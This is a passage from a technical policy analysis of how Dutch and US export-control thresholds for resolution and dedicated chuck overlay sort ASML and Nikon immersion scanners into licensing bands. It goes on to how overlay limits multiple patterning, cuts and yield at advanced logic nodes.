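The exact K factor matters little, because any value from about 0.22 to 0.31 would put ASML's immersion scanners at 45 nm or below and its dry scanners above that. Graphien objects that 0.25 gives immersion scanners a resolution they cannot reach, because the lowest usable value is 0.27. The objection is technically correct, but using 0.27 would give 38.6 nm for the immersion scanners and 56 nm for the dry ones, with the same legal result.

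BIS restricts a scanner only if it meets both the resolution and overlay conditions, so the overlay limits exempt some of the immersion scanners that the new K factor brings in. Graphien also feared that the new K factor would by itself ban every immersion scanner, even the XT:1700i, which ASML stopped making more than a decade ago. That would be true if resolution were the only condition.

### The same lens with different overlay

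Resolution does not distinguish one modern immersion scanner from another. ASML quotes an NA of 1.35 and a best resolution of 38 nm for the NXT:1965Ci, 1980Di, 2000i and 2050i alike. The newer models place the pattern more accurately:

- The NXT:1980Di has a flatter wafer table and better calibration of the grid that the machine uses to measure positions, according to ASML.
- The NXT:2050i has a stiffer wafer stage with built-in damping. Raaijmakers reports that this more than halved the overlay errors from the stage's movements. The machine also measures 55 alignment marks on each wafer, compared with 28 on the NXT:2000i, so it has a better map of how the wafer has deformed.
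- ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* describes a new device for correcting lens distortion and an alignment sensor that uses 12 colours of light instead of 4.
- ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* attributes much of that model's improvement to a diamond wafer table, which keeps its overlay stable without regular maintenance.

### Finding the right overlay figure

Manufacturers publish several kinds of overlay figure, and the rules use only dedicated chuck overlay (DCO). ASML gives the number 2.5 nm for five different immersion scanners, with three different meanings:

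- In ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*, it is the DCO.
- For the NXT:1980Di, and in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, it is the matched-machine overlay.
- For the NXT:2000i, and in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, it is the "cross-matching" overlay on real products, meaning the error between a layer from an EUV scanner and a layer from this machine.

Anyone who took all five figures for DCO would put all five machines just outside the second band. Only the NXT:1965Ci belongs there.

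The NXT:2000i has caused similar confusion. Raaijmakers gives its overlay as 1.4 nm, in the same series as the NXT:2050i's 1 nm, which is a DCO specification. *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* (Shilov, 2018) gives an "overlay budget" of 1.9 nm. This is probably not a DCO, which would put the machine in the second band, because the article's budget for the preceding generation, which includes the NXT:1980Di, is 2.5 nm. That is the NXT:1980Di's matched-machine figure, and its DCO is 1.6 nm.

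ASML's product pages give no DCO figure for some models, but a company statement shows how ASML classifies them. When the Netherlands added the second band in September 2024, ASML said it would need Dutch licences for the "NXT:1970i and 1980i", and that the Dutch requirement already applied to the NXT:2000i and later immersion systems (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*). The NXT:1970Ci must therefore have a DCO above 1.50 nm and no higher than 2.40 nm.

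*High overlay accuracy for double patterning using an immersion scanner* (Shiba, Makino and colleagues, 2012) describes Nikon's S620D as capable of 2 nm overlay and reports further improvement in its successor, the S621D. Later Nikon models may well fall below 1.50 nm.

In the table, "none found" means that no public DCO figure turned up for the model.

| Immersion scanner | DCO | Basis | Band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
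| ASML XT models, such as the XT:1700i | None found | Older than the NXT:1950i, so probably above 3 nm | Probably neither |
| ASML NXT:1950i | 3 nm | Raaijmakers, who says only "overlay error" | Neither |
| ASML NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm or less | Specification from ASML | Neither |
| ASML NXT:1970Ci | None found | ASML's statement in Tom's Hardware | Second |
| ASML NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm or less | Specification from ASML | Second |
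| ASML NXT:1980Ei | None found | The same statement, if "1980i" means the whole family | Probably second |
| ASML NXT:1980Fi | None found | The same statement; ASML gives the same matched-machine overlay as for the 1980Di | Probably second |
| ASML NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | Raaijmakers, and ASML's statement | First |
| ASML NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | Specification in Raaijmakers | First |
| ASML NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | ASML | First |
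| ASML NXT:2150i | None found | ASML's statement; ASML gives 15% better overlay on products than the 2100i | First |
| Nikon S620D | 2 nm | Shiba and colleagues, who say only "overlay" | Probably second |
| Nikon S621D | Better than the S620D | Shiba and colleagues | Probably second |
| Later Nikon models, up to the S636E | None found | | Unknown |

ASML currently lists five immersion models, the NXT:1980Fi, 2000i, 2050i, 2100i and 2150i, and exporting any of them outside the EU requires a licence. ASML no longer lists the NXT:1965Ci, its newest immersion scanner outside both bands.

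Neither test measures a scanner's speed. The NXT:1980Fi prints 330 wafers an hour and the NXT:2050i prints 295, yet the faster machine is in the band with the looser American controls.

Some scanners also have overlay figures very close to the thresholds. The NXT:2000i is 0.1 nm below the 1.50 nm limit, the NXT:1980Di is 0.1 nm above it, and the NXT:1965Ci is 0.1 nm above the 2.40 nm limit. With margins this small, how a manufacturer measures and reports overlay can decide which band a scanner falls into.

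### Two figures for the NXT:1980Di

When the first NXT:1980Di shipped, ASML (2015) announced that it was "demonstrating" a DCO of 1.2 nm. ASML's product page lists 1.6 nm or less. The 1.2 nm figure would put the machine in the first band, while the 1.6 nm figure puts it in the second.

The two figures probably describe the same performance. The press release reports a result, while the product page gives an upper limit, which has to allow for machines and wafers that do less well. For matched machines, ASML announced about 2 nm in 2015 and specifies 2.5 nm or less, so the announced figure is 80% of the specified one, compared with 75% for DCO. On the NXT:2050i, the errors on the best test wafers were 70 to 80% of the specification. The gap on the NXT:1980Di is therefore about normal for a good test result and a specification.

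Differences in wafer coverage may also contribute. The product page describes its overlay figures as "full-wafer-coverage", while the press release does not say how much of the wafer the test covered. Errors tend to grow towards the edge of a wafer, so a test that left out the edge would give a lower overlay figure.

Machines with the same name can also have different equipment. ASML offered the NXT:1980Di with optional extras, including an alignment sensor that improves contrast. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum et al., 2016) describes such a sensor and a system that controls the mask's temperature, although both mainly reduce errors on real products. The dry XT:1460K is a clearer example, because ASML specifies its DCO of 3.5 nm only for machines with a particular upgrade package.

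### What "maximum" could mean

Neither government defines the "maximum" DCO value for which it sets its limits. There are at least three ways to read the term:

- **The specification.** The maximum is the highest value that the manufacturer allows for the model. For the NXT:1980Di this is 1.6 nm.
- **The best demonstrated result.** This reading treats overlay as a capability, as the rules do with resolution, where they ask what the machine is able to print. It gives 1.2 nm, although "maximum" is an odd word for the lowest error a machine has achieved.
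- **The largest single error.** If the specification is a three-sigma figure, the largest of several thousand readings would probably be about 20% higher. For the NXT:1980Di this would be roughly 1.9 nm.

The next table applies these readings to four scanners. Where no test result is available, the second column assumes that the best result is 75% of the specification, as on the NXT:1980Di. The last column assumes that every specification is a three-sigma figure, which ASML does not confirm.

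| Scanner | Specification | Best result | Largest single error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm: neither band | About 1.9 nm: second | About 3.0 nm: neither |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm: second | 1.2 nm: first | About 1.9 nm: second |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm: first | About 1.1 nm: first | About 1.7 nm: second |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm: first | 0.7 to 0.8 nm: first | About 1.2 nm: first |

Only the NXT:2050i stays in the same band throughout. If the best result counted, the controls would be stricter than they are now, because the NXT:1980Di would move up to the first band and the NXT:1965Ci would enter the second.

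In practice, ASML and the licensing authorities appear to use the specification. Graphien reports that the Dutch rules of 2023 allowed exports of the NXT:1980Di and blocked anything newer, which would be inconsistent with a DCO of 1.2 nm for that machine. In October 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that ASML's chief executive expected the new American rule to affect shipments of the NXT:1980Di to China. That rule covered foreign scanners with little American content only if they fell in the second band.

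In a more direct statement in September 2024, quoted by Tom's Hardware, ASML cited the American zero de minimis provision as the reason it would now apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. The provision covered only scanners with a DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, so ASML had been applying for American licences on the basis that the NXT:1980Di was in the second band.

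The choice of DCO figure mattered most between 1 September 2023 and 6 September 2024. During that period the NXT:1980Di needed no Dutch licence with a DCO of 1.6 nm, but would have needed one for every destination outside the EU with a DCO of 1.2 nm. Since then the scanner has needed a Dutch licence on either figure. The figure still determines whether it belongs on the EU list or the Dutch national list, and which American rules apply.

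### Test wafers, specifications and products

ASML's "champion" wafers show what a design can do under favourable conditions. Other machines of the same model also have to meet the specification, so a typical machine should perform somewhat better than the specification and somewhat worse than the champion results.

A regulator who used measurements instead would have to test each scanner. Two NXT:1980Di machines could fall into different bands if one measured 1.45 nm and the other 1.55 nm, and either result could change after maintenance. With a specification, every machine of a model has the same status, and the exporter knows it before the sale. The weakness is that the regulator relies on a number the manufacturer chooses.

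Neither figure predicts the overlay on finished chips. Raaijmakers reports a best result of 1.2 nm between an NXT:2050i and an EUV scanner, from a test on six wafers. ASML gives 2.5 nm for the same combination on customers' products.

### Software can move a machine between bands

Because the specification decides the band, a manufacturer could change a scanner's legal status without changing its hardware. Graphien notes in *Lithography* that many of ASML's overlay improvements came from software, such as new correction algorithms or additional measurements. ASML could therefore use software to worsen a newer scanner's DCO to 2.5 nm, which would put it outside both bands. The buyer would still get the newer scanner's higher speed. If the rules later changed, or if the fab sold the scanner to a company outside China, ASML could restore the original overlay with another update.

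Graphien suggested that ASML could do this, much as Nvidia designed slower chips for China. It would work only if the authorities accepted the restricted value as the machine's maximum DCO and the buyer could not remove the restriction.

Upgrades can move a scanner in the opposite direction. In 2015 ASML said it could upgrade every NXT:1970Ci at the customer's fab to the performance of an NXT:1980Di. Both models are in the second band, so that upgrade alone would not change a machine's legal status. But ASML now says upgrade packages can bring "any NXT system" to the latest technology. That would include the NXT:1965Ci, which can leave the EU without a scanner licence and has the same NA as the machines in the first band.

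## How do resolution and overlay limit the chips a scanner can make?

All of ASML's current immersion scanners print the same finest pitch in one exposure, about 76 nm. Fabs have still used such machines for logic nodes from 28 nm to 7 nm, because they can build a denser layer in several steps. The 45 nm threshold therefore does not mark the boundary of any node. The overlay thresholds don't either, because the overlay a layer needs depends on its pitch, the patterning method and how many faulty chips the fab can accept.

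### The limit of one exposure

The 76 nm pitch is twice the 38 nm resolution that ASML specifies, and it applies to plain parallel lines. Real chip layers are harder to print. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0 2015 Edition Lithography* (2015), part of a forecast the chip industry used to compile, puts the practical limit at a half-pitch of 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm. At the theoretical limit, a half-pitch of about 36 nm, tiny errors in focus or exposure would spoil the pattern, and the scanner could not print a line end or a bend. The roadmap cites a published 22 nm chip whose tightest metal layers had a pitch of 80 nm. Its lowest metal layer had more complicated shapes, so the designers widened the pitch there to 84 nm.

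ITRS describes such limits as "cliffs". For lines, the next ones come at a half-pitch of about 20 nm, where pattern doubling stops working, and at about 10 nm, where quadrupling stops working. Going below one of these limits adds cost and process steps, so chipmakers tend to keep a layer's half-pitch just above it.

### Repeated litho-etch

The most direct way past the first cliff is to split a layer between two masks. For lines at a pitch of 40 nm, it works like this:

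1. Design software assigns every second line to the first mask and the rest to the second, so each mask has a pitch of 80 nm.
2. The scanner prints the first set of lines. The fab etches them into a hard mask, a durable film above the material it wants to pattern.
3. The fab coats the wafer with fresh resist, and the scanner prints the second set between the first.
4. A final etch transfers both sets into the material underneath.

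Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. It takes two exposures, and a denser layer can take three or four. The masks can contain line ends and fairly complicated shapes, so the lines usually don't need a separate cut mask.

Overlay error changes the width of the gaps between lines. At a 40 nm pitch with equal lines and gaps, each gap should be 20 nm wide. If the second set of lines lands 1.5 nm too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 21.5 and 18.5 nm, an error of 7.5%. An overlay error of 2.4 nm gives gaps of 22.4 and 17.6 nm, an error of 12%.

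*International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Lithography* (ITRS, 2013) requires both lines and gaps to stay within 12% of their intended width after etching. At this pitch, an overlay error of 2.4 nm uses up the whole tolerance. An error of 1.5 nm leaves about 1.9 nm for variations in line width, if the errors are independent and add as the root of the sum of their squares.

| Pitch | Intended gap | Change from 1.5 nm overlay error | Change from 2.4 nm overlay error |
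| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 nm | 32 nm | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| 40 nm | 20 nm | 7.5% | 12% |
| 36 nm | 18 nm | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 30 nm | 15 nm | 10% | 16% |
| 24 nm | 12 nm | 12.5% | 20% |

*Overlay error statistics for multiple-exposure patterning* explains that a constant shift between the two exposures, unlike random errors, produces two distinct groups of gaps, wide and narrow. If the masks define the insulation, the metal wires that fill the gaps have two widths, which disturbs the circuit's timing. If the masks define the wires, the insulation in the gaps varies instead and can break down where it is thin.

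The calculation above also assumes that the scanner aligns the second exposure to the first. Fabs often align both to an earlier layer, because the connections to that layer matter more. Each exposure then has its own independent alignment error, so the expected overlay error between the two grows by a factor of the square root of two. An error of 1.5 nm becomes 2.1 nm, and one of 2.4 nm becomes 3.4 nm. In the paper's measurements, the error was significantly lower than this estimate, because errors common to both exposures cancel.

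### Self-aligned patterning

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids the second exposure for the lines. Take the same target pitch of 40 nm:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and the fab turns them into temporary ridges 20 nm wide, called mandrels.
2. The fab deposits a film 20 nm thick over everything, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. An etch that works straight downwards removes the film from the horizontal surfaces. The film on the sides remains and forms a spacer on each side of every mandrel.
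4. The fab removes the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is 40 nm.
5. An etch transfers the spacer pattern into the layer below, and at least one more mask cuts the long lines into useful pieces.

The process produces two kinds of gap. The first is as wide as the mandrel that used to fill it. The second is the space between neighbouring spacers, which is 80 − 20 − 2 × 20 = 20 nm wide. If the film is 1 nm too thick, the second gap shrinks by 2 nm. If the mandrel is 1 nm too wide, the first gap grows by 1 nm and the second shrinks by 1 nm. Overlay does not affect either gap, because one exposure fixes the positions of all the lines.

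ITRS sets tolerances for each step to keep the gaps within the same 12%. Mandrel width may vary by up to 6% of the half-pitch, and its average error may be up to 4%. For the film, both limits are 3%. Together, these tolerances give an error of 11.1% in the most sensitive gap. With SADP, spacing therefore depends on deposition and etching equipment instead of the scanner's overlay.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the process, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second set, so each printed line produces four final lines. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, a newsletter article by chentfred, gives the minimum pitch for a lens with an NA of 1.35 as 19 nm, a quarter of 76 nm. The film tolerance tightens from 3% to 2% of the half-pitch because the errors of two films now add up. Flash memory makers were using SAQP in production by 2013, two years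 before ASML shipped the first NXT:1980Di.

| Method | Finest line pitch, starting from 76 nm | Exposures for the lines | Extra cut masks | What overlay affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single exposure | 76 nm | 1 | Usually none | Connections between layers |
| Litho-etch, twice | 38 nm | 2 | Usually none | Gaps between lines, and connections |
| Litho-etch, three times | 25 nm | 3 | Usually none | Gaps between lines, and connections |
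| SADP | 38 nm | 1 | At least 1 | Cuts and connections |
| SAQP | 19 nm | 1 | At least 1, often 2 or 3 | Cuts and connections |

The finest pitches in the table assume perfect process control. With repeated litho-etch, overlay error sets a limit before the pitch gets that fine. Even if the fab controlled everything else perfectly, an overlay error of 2.4 nm would break the 12% rule at pitches below 40 nm, and an error of 1.5 nm would break it below 25 nm.

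Self-aligned methods restrict the designer because all the lines in a layer have to run in one direction without bends. SAQP also naturally groups features into pairs of pairs, while litho-etch allows more freedom in their size and spacing (chentfred, *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*). A chip's wiring often needs that freedom, but the fins of its transistors usually don't. Fabs therefore adopted self-aligned methods early for fins and flash memory, and kept repeated litho-etch for many metal layers.

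### Cuts and vias

Overlay matters again when the lines are cut, because the cut mask needs a separate exposure and its openings have to land on the right lines. Siemens (2016), which makes software that designers use to prepare multiple-patterning masks, explains that misalignment still causes less variation than it does in LELE, because the second mask only trims lines that are already in position.

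ITRS has a formula for the overlay that a cut needs. An opening as wide as the pitch, centred on one line, has edges halfway across the gaps on either side. Each edge can move by a quarter of the pitch before it touches a line. From this the roadmap subtracts half the error in the most sensitive gap and 5% of the pitch for variation in the size of the opening:

permitted overlay error = 25% of pitch − gap error / 2 − 5% of pitch

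With SAQP the gap error is 10.8% of the half-pitch, so the permitted overlay error is about 17% of the pitch, or 6.2 nm at a pitch of 36 nm, 4.8 nm at 28 nm and 3.3 nm at 19 nm. By this rule, any scanner in either band could cut the densest lines that SAQP can make. But the rule is lenient, because it uses three-sigma tolerances and an advanced chip can have hundreds of millions of cuts.

Small holes are also harder to print than lines, whether they serve as cuts or as vias between layers. Using two masks halves the pitch of lines but reduces the pitch of a dense grid of holes by only about 30%, because holes have neighbours in both directions. Halving the grid's pitch takes four masks. In the roadmaps, double patterning of holes with an immersion scanner begins below a pitch of about 100 nm. If the number of masks keeps growing with the inverse square of the pitch, a dense grid needs four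 masks at 51 nm, six at 42 nm and nine at 34 nm. Real layouts often need fewer because they leave many positions empty. But ITRS expected in 2015 that quadruple patterning would no longer be enough for holes as early as 2019, two to five years before the same happened for lines.

Fabs can make cuts and vias less sensitive to overlay errors. In a self-aligned via, the existing lines determine the sides of the hole, so a slightly misplaced opening still produces a hole in the right place. *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* forecasts wider use of these vias because they reduce placement errors and let designers pack features more closely.

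A similar method works for cuts. Neighbouring lines can be made of different materials, so that an etch that removes only one material leaves the next line intact. In *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, chentfred explains that a cut can then extend well beyond its own line without harming the neighbour. According to SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, this approach needs a second mask, so that each material has its own, but it tolerates overlay errors better than a single cut.

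### An edge placement error budget

Edge placement error is how far a feature's edge lands from its intended position. It includes overlay error, variation in the feature's size and roughness along its edge. Semiconductor Engineering's *Patterning Problems Pile Up* gives a rule of thumb that the total must stay within about a quarter of the pitch.

*Overlay and Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics* (Mack and Adel, 2023) includes a budget that shows how much of this total comes from overlay. The example is a process from the Belgian research institute imec, roughly equivalent to the industry's 5 nm node. SAQP makes lines 14 nm wide at a pitch of 28 nm, and a second exposure cuts them with openings 28 nm across. A perfectly centred opening extends past the line by (28 − 14) / 2 = 7 nm on each side. If errors use up those 7 nm, a strip of the line survives and connects the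 two ends, so the cut fails.

The budget has this form:

edge placement error = systematic error + k × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the random errors combined, and k depends on how many failures the fab can accept. For one failure in a million cuts k is 4.75, and for one in a billion it is 6. The combined variation follows from:

σ² = ¼ × (size variation of cut and line)² + (local placement variation)² + (overlay variation)²

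Mack and Adel chose values that they considered reasonable from experience. In nanometres, the cut's size has a standard deviation of 0.8 across the wafer and 0.9 locally, and the line's has 0.6 and 0.7. Random local shifts add 0.5 for the cut and 0.4 for the line. The terms other than overlay therefore come to:

¼ × (0.8² + 0.9² + 0.6² + 0.7²) + 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.985

If the two legal thresholds are three-sigma values, the overlay variation is 0.5 nm at the first threshold and 0.8 nm at the second. The second value happens to be the one in Mack and Adel's example. Holding everything else fixed and setting the systematic error to zero gives the following results:

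| | Overlay 1.50 nm | Overlay 2.40 nm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined standard deviation | 1.11 nm | 1.27 nm |
| Edge placement error at one failure per million | 5.3 nm | 6.1 nm |
| Edge placement error at one failure per billion | 6.7 nm | 7.6 nm |
| Space available | 7.0 nm | 7.0 nm |
| Incomplete cuts per billion | 0.3 | 40 |

Overlay that is 60% worse increases the total error by only about 15%, because the other variations are larger. But the failure rate is so sensitive to the total error that it rises more than a hundredfold. On a chip with 100 million such cuts, the average number of incomplete cuts would rise from 0.03 to 4. Most chips would work in the first case and hardly any in the second, unless the design could tolerate failed cuts.

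The table counts only incomplete cuts, but an opening can also reach the next line and damage it. The model's equations for this failure include the variation in the gaps. With all the failures included, the rate is about 1 per million cuts at an overlay of 1.50 nm and 7 per million at 2.40 nm. A chip with 100 million cuts would then have about 100 or 700 failures, so neither overlay would be good enough for a simple cut.

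Selective etching solves much of this problem. If the etch cannot harm the neighbouring line, incomplete cuts are the only remaining failure, and the fab can reduce them by making the opening wider. Widening it from 28 to 30 nm adds 1 nm on each side. At an overlay of 2.40 nm, this reduces incomplete cuts from 40 to about 0.35 per billion, almost the rate at 1.50 nm with the 28 nm opening. To compensate for the worse scanner in this way, the fab needs another mask and a more complicated etch.

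These results depend on treating overlay as random. If the full 1.50 or 2.40 nm were instead a constant shift in one direction, the edge placement error at one failure per million would be 6.2 or 7.1 nm, and 7.1 nm would exceed the space available. The example also uses an EUV scanner for the cut, so the relevant overlay is between two different machines. An immersion scanner would need several masks to make openings this dense, each with its own overlay error.

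### What each node needs

The successor roadmap, IRDS's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020), gives dimensions and overlay requirements for recent logic nodes. The table's requirements for 28 and 14 nm are the older ITRS targets, as reproduced in a presentation by NIST (2013), the US standards institute. The ITRS set these targets by calendar year, so the table uses the 2012 targets for 28 nm and the 2014 targets for 14 nm. The pitches for these two nodes are typical of large manufacturers. Semiconductor Engineering published the mask layer counts in 2017, when those for 7 and 5 nm were still forecasts.

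| Logic node | Tightest metal pitch | Tightest fin pitch | Patterning of the tightest layers | Overlay requirement | Mask layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 nm | About 90 nm | No fins | Single immersion exposure | 6.4 nm | 40 to 50 |
| 14 nm | 52 to 64 nm | 42 to 48 nm | Repeated litho-etch or SADP | 4.8 nm | 60 |
| 7 nm | 36 nm | 32 nm | SADP and SAQP with immersion, or EUV | 3.6 nm | 80 to 85 without EUV |
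| 5 nm | 30 nm | 28 nm | EUV, with immersion SAQP possible for some layers | 3.0 nm | 100 |

The roadmap's lithography chapter pairs 2020 with a 5 nm node and a metal pitch of 30 nm, but the most advanced logic products shipped that year had a tightest metal pitch of 36 nm, according to IRDS authors quoted by the trade website EDACafe (2020).

An immersion scanner could reach every node in the table if line pitch were the only limit, since SAQP goes down to a 19 nm pitch. The IRDS overlay requirement is 20% of the metal half-pitch, and both legal thresholds are well below it at the 7 and 5 nm nodes. The requirement falls to 2.4 nm only at the 3 nm node, where the metal pitch is 24 nm.

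A scanner's DCO is only part of the overlay error on a finished chip. If the other errors are independent of it, a scanner with a DCO of 2.40 nm leaves 2.7 nm for them at the 7 nm node and 1.8 nm at the 5 nm node. A scanner with a DCO of 1.50 nm leaves 3.3 nm and 2.6 nm, which is about 22% more at 7 nm and 44% more at 5 nm.

For 2022, IRDS lists an overlay requirement of 3.4 nm for DRAM, at a half-pitch of 17 nm, and 2.4 nm for logic. Modern flash memory stacks its cells vertically and has relatively large features, so it can improve without finer patterning. A single DCO limit therefore affects logic, DRAM and flash at different points in their development.

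### 7 nm and 10 nm chips without EUV

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began volume production of its first 7 nm process in 2018 using only DUV scanners. It introduced EUV a year later in a revised version. In 2019, Intel's 10 nm process, which has a similar density, also reached volume production without EUV. IRDS confirms that some manufacturers used EUV and others used immersion for the critical layers of the 7 nm node.

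Neither company publishes a list of its scanners, but the dates narrow the possibilities. *Overlay and edge placement control strategies for the 7nm node* (Mulkens, Hanna and colleagues at ASML, 2015) compared multiple patterning with EUV for 10 and 7 nm logic, using experimental data from the NXT:1960Bi and NXT:1970Ci immersion scanners and extrapolating the errors from 10 nm to 7 nm. ASML shipped the first NXT:1980Di in September 2015, with a specified DCO of 1.6 nm. The next year, de Graaf and colleagues presented it as a machine for 7 and 5 nm production.

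By early 2017, according to Semiconductor Engineering, 10 and 7 nm chips were moving into early production while EUV was not yet in production use. ASML first shipped the NXT:2000i, the oldest model in the first band, in 2018. Chipmakers must therefore have developed these processes, and started making chips with them, on the NXT:1980Di or older immersion scanners. So a 7 nm process can work without a first-band machine, although TSMC and Intel may have made some later chips on NXT:2000i machines that they added as they increased production.

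TSMC and Intel had very different results with the same generation of equipment. TSMC chose a minimum metal pitch of 40 nm, at the limit for doubling. Intel chose 36 nm, just past that limit, and needed SAQP for its densest metal layers. Intel's process arrived several years late, which the company blamed partly on its ambitious density target and the number of patterning steps. The comparison suggests that the choice of pitch and process can matter more than a few tenths of a nanometre in overlay, although Intel's process also had other difficult new features.

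Both companies also had experienced engineers, the best measuring equipment and full support from ASML, advantages that a scanner's specification does not include.

### What worse overlay costs

A fab using a scanner with worse overlay can accept a lower yield, or change the process or the design to make overlay matter less. After each exposure, the fab measures overlay on test marks. If the error is above a set limit, it strips the resist and prints the layer again, which takes scanner time but saves the wafer. The fab cannot correct the error after etching the pattern. A scanner with a worse DCO causes more of these repeats and leaves less room for errors from other machines.

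Adding masks makes the process more tolerant but slower. ASML says the NXT:1980Di exposes 275 wafers an hour, so one machine can complete a four-exposure layer on at most about 69 wafers an hour. Every extra exposure also needs its own coating, development and usually etching, and can add defects. Semiconductor Engineering reported that EUV was expected to reduce the 80 to 85 mask layers of a 7 nm chip to 60 or fewer.

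Designers can also leave more space. In Mack and Adel's example, the space available is a quarter of the pitch. With the other variations fixed, keeping failures to one per billion requires a pitch of about 27 nm at an overlay of 1.50 nm and 31 nm at 2.40 nm. If this rule set the height of a whole circuit block, the block would be about 15% larger at the larger overlay, and the fab would get fewer chips from each wafer. Stricter failure targets widen the difference. Gabor, Brendler and colleagues calculated in *Edge placement error fundamentals and impact of EUV* (2018) that a high yield requires testing design rules at seven to eight standard deviations instead of the traditional four.

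Some chips will work but run more slowly, and the fab may be able to sell them as slower versions. It can also process fewer wafers an hour to get better overlay.

Overlay can make a particular process unworkable. At a pitch of 36 nm, two litho-etch steps with an overlay of 2.4 nm break the 12% rule however well the fab controls everything else. But SAQP can make lines at the same pitch, so the node remains possible. For cuts and vias, the fab can use selective etching, more masks or a looser design.

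These remedies have limits. ITRS warned in 2013 that many exposures and spacer steps could require process control that was "undoable", and that doubling or tripling the exposures on key layers could quickly become unaffordable. No published result identifies a logic node that works with a DCO of 1.50 nm and fails at 2.40 nm. The experience with 7 nm does not show what is possible across the whole second band, because the NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm, is close to the band's better end. Production would be harder on a machine at 2.40 nm, and the budget for a 5 nm process suggests that the extra errors would first appear as lost yield, more masks and larger chips.

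## Why did regulators choose 45, 1.50 and 2.40 nm?

The Dutch and American governments have explained why they control immersion scanners, but neither their rules nor the Dutch ministers' statements to parliament contain a calculation that leads to any of the three numbers. The reasons for the exact values must therefore be inferred, mainly from the dates of the rules and the scanners on either side of each limit.

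### What the governments have said

BIS explained its overlay limits in two sentences of the October 2023 rule. It wrote that the limits reflect advances in immersion equipment and the "corresponding decrease" in the feature size of advanced-node chips. It added that this equipment is necessary "to improve resolution by reducing the total edge placement error".

The second sentence is loosely worded, because better overlay doesn't change what a lens can resolve in one exposure. The sentence makes more sense for multiple patterning, where smaller placement errors let a fab fit the lines from several exposures closer together. That is a reason to have an overlay limit, but it doesn't favour a particular value. In the 5 nm example from Mack and Adel, increasing overlay from 1.50 nm to 2.40 nm raised the total error by about 15%, with no sudden change at either limit.

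BIS's wider argument is that AI systems built on advanced-node chips would make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and would help with radar, jamming and electronic warfare. It also cited China's goal of having a military by 2027 that could deter US intervention in a crisis over Taiwan.

The Dutch ministry also gave military reasons. In its 2023 notes in Staatscourant, it described the listed equipment as intended for chips with an "advanced architecture", which could make a crucial contribution to advanced weapons. When it added the second band in 2024, its notes said only that these scanners "can also" be relevant to such chips. The weaker wording suits machines that fabs also use for ordinary chips. The ministry did not define "advanced architecture" or link it to an overlay figure in either set of notes.

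Trade minister Reinette Klever gave two slightly different reasons for the 2024 extension. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she said technological advances had increased the security risks. A month later, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), she told the lower house of parliament that the government had added older machines because of "advancing insight" into their relevance to advanced chips.

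The industry had known since at least 2016 that the NXT:1980Di could help make advanced chips, so the new insight was more likely about what Chinese fabs could do with it. Between the two Dutch rules, Huawei launched a phone that reportedly contained a 7 nm chip made in China (van Gerven, 2023, *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government*).

### Confidential talks

If a derivation exists, it may be in confidential government papers. Klever's predecessor, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the first Dutch controls in a letter of 8 March 2023, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). She wrote that talks with international partners had shown the need for specific extra controls. The government would propose them to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members keep proposals confidential, but she expected little success because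 Russia could block them. BIS also wrote that it was acting in anticipation of formal adoption by Wassenaar. The two governments may have worked out the limits while preparing these proposals, but neither has confirmed this.

Dutch ministers have refused to discuss what the United States asked for. In 2022, members of parliament asked whether Don Graves, the American deputy commerce secretary, had requested a ban on exports of older DUV machines that June. The minister cited the confidentiality of the conversation (Tweede Kamer, 2022). Minister Klever gave the same answer in 2024 when members asked about American pressure.

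The public comments that BIS answered in October 2023 don't help explain the limits either. They were about its 2022 rule, and none of the 63 topics that BIS drew from them is about overlay.

The Dutch government was the first to publish the 1.50 nm limit, and BIS was the first to publish the 2.4 nm limit. This is a small clue that the search for a reason should start with the Dutch government for 1.50 nm and the US government for 2.4 nm, even if both limits came out of joint talks.

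### How much room the regulators had

Each limit could have been somewhat different without changing the status of any ASML scanner with a known specification:

| Limit | Values with the same effect | Nearest scanners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 nm | 35.7 nm to just under 51.9 nm | Immersion at 35.7 nm, dry at 51.9 nm |
| 1.50 nm | 1.4 nm to just under 1.6 nm | NXT:2000i at 1.4 nm, NXT:1980Di at 1.6 nm |
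| 2.40 nm | 1.6 nm to just under 2.5 nm, if the NXT:1970Ci is left aside | NXT:1980Di at 1.6 nm, NXT:1965Ci at 2.5 nm |

Regulators took the 45 nm limit from the older control list and lowered the K factor to bring in immersion scanners. They could have chosen a new limit or written "immersion", as Japan did. Keeping the old number and formula changed less of a text that many countries already shared, which would have suited governments that hoped Wassenaar would adopt the change. No official has given this as the reason.

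### Why 1.50 nm?

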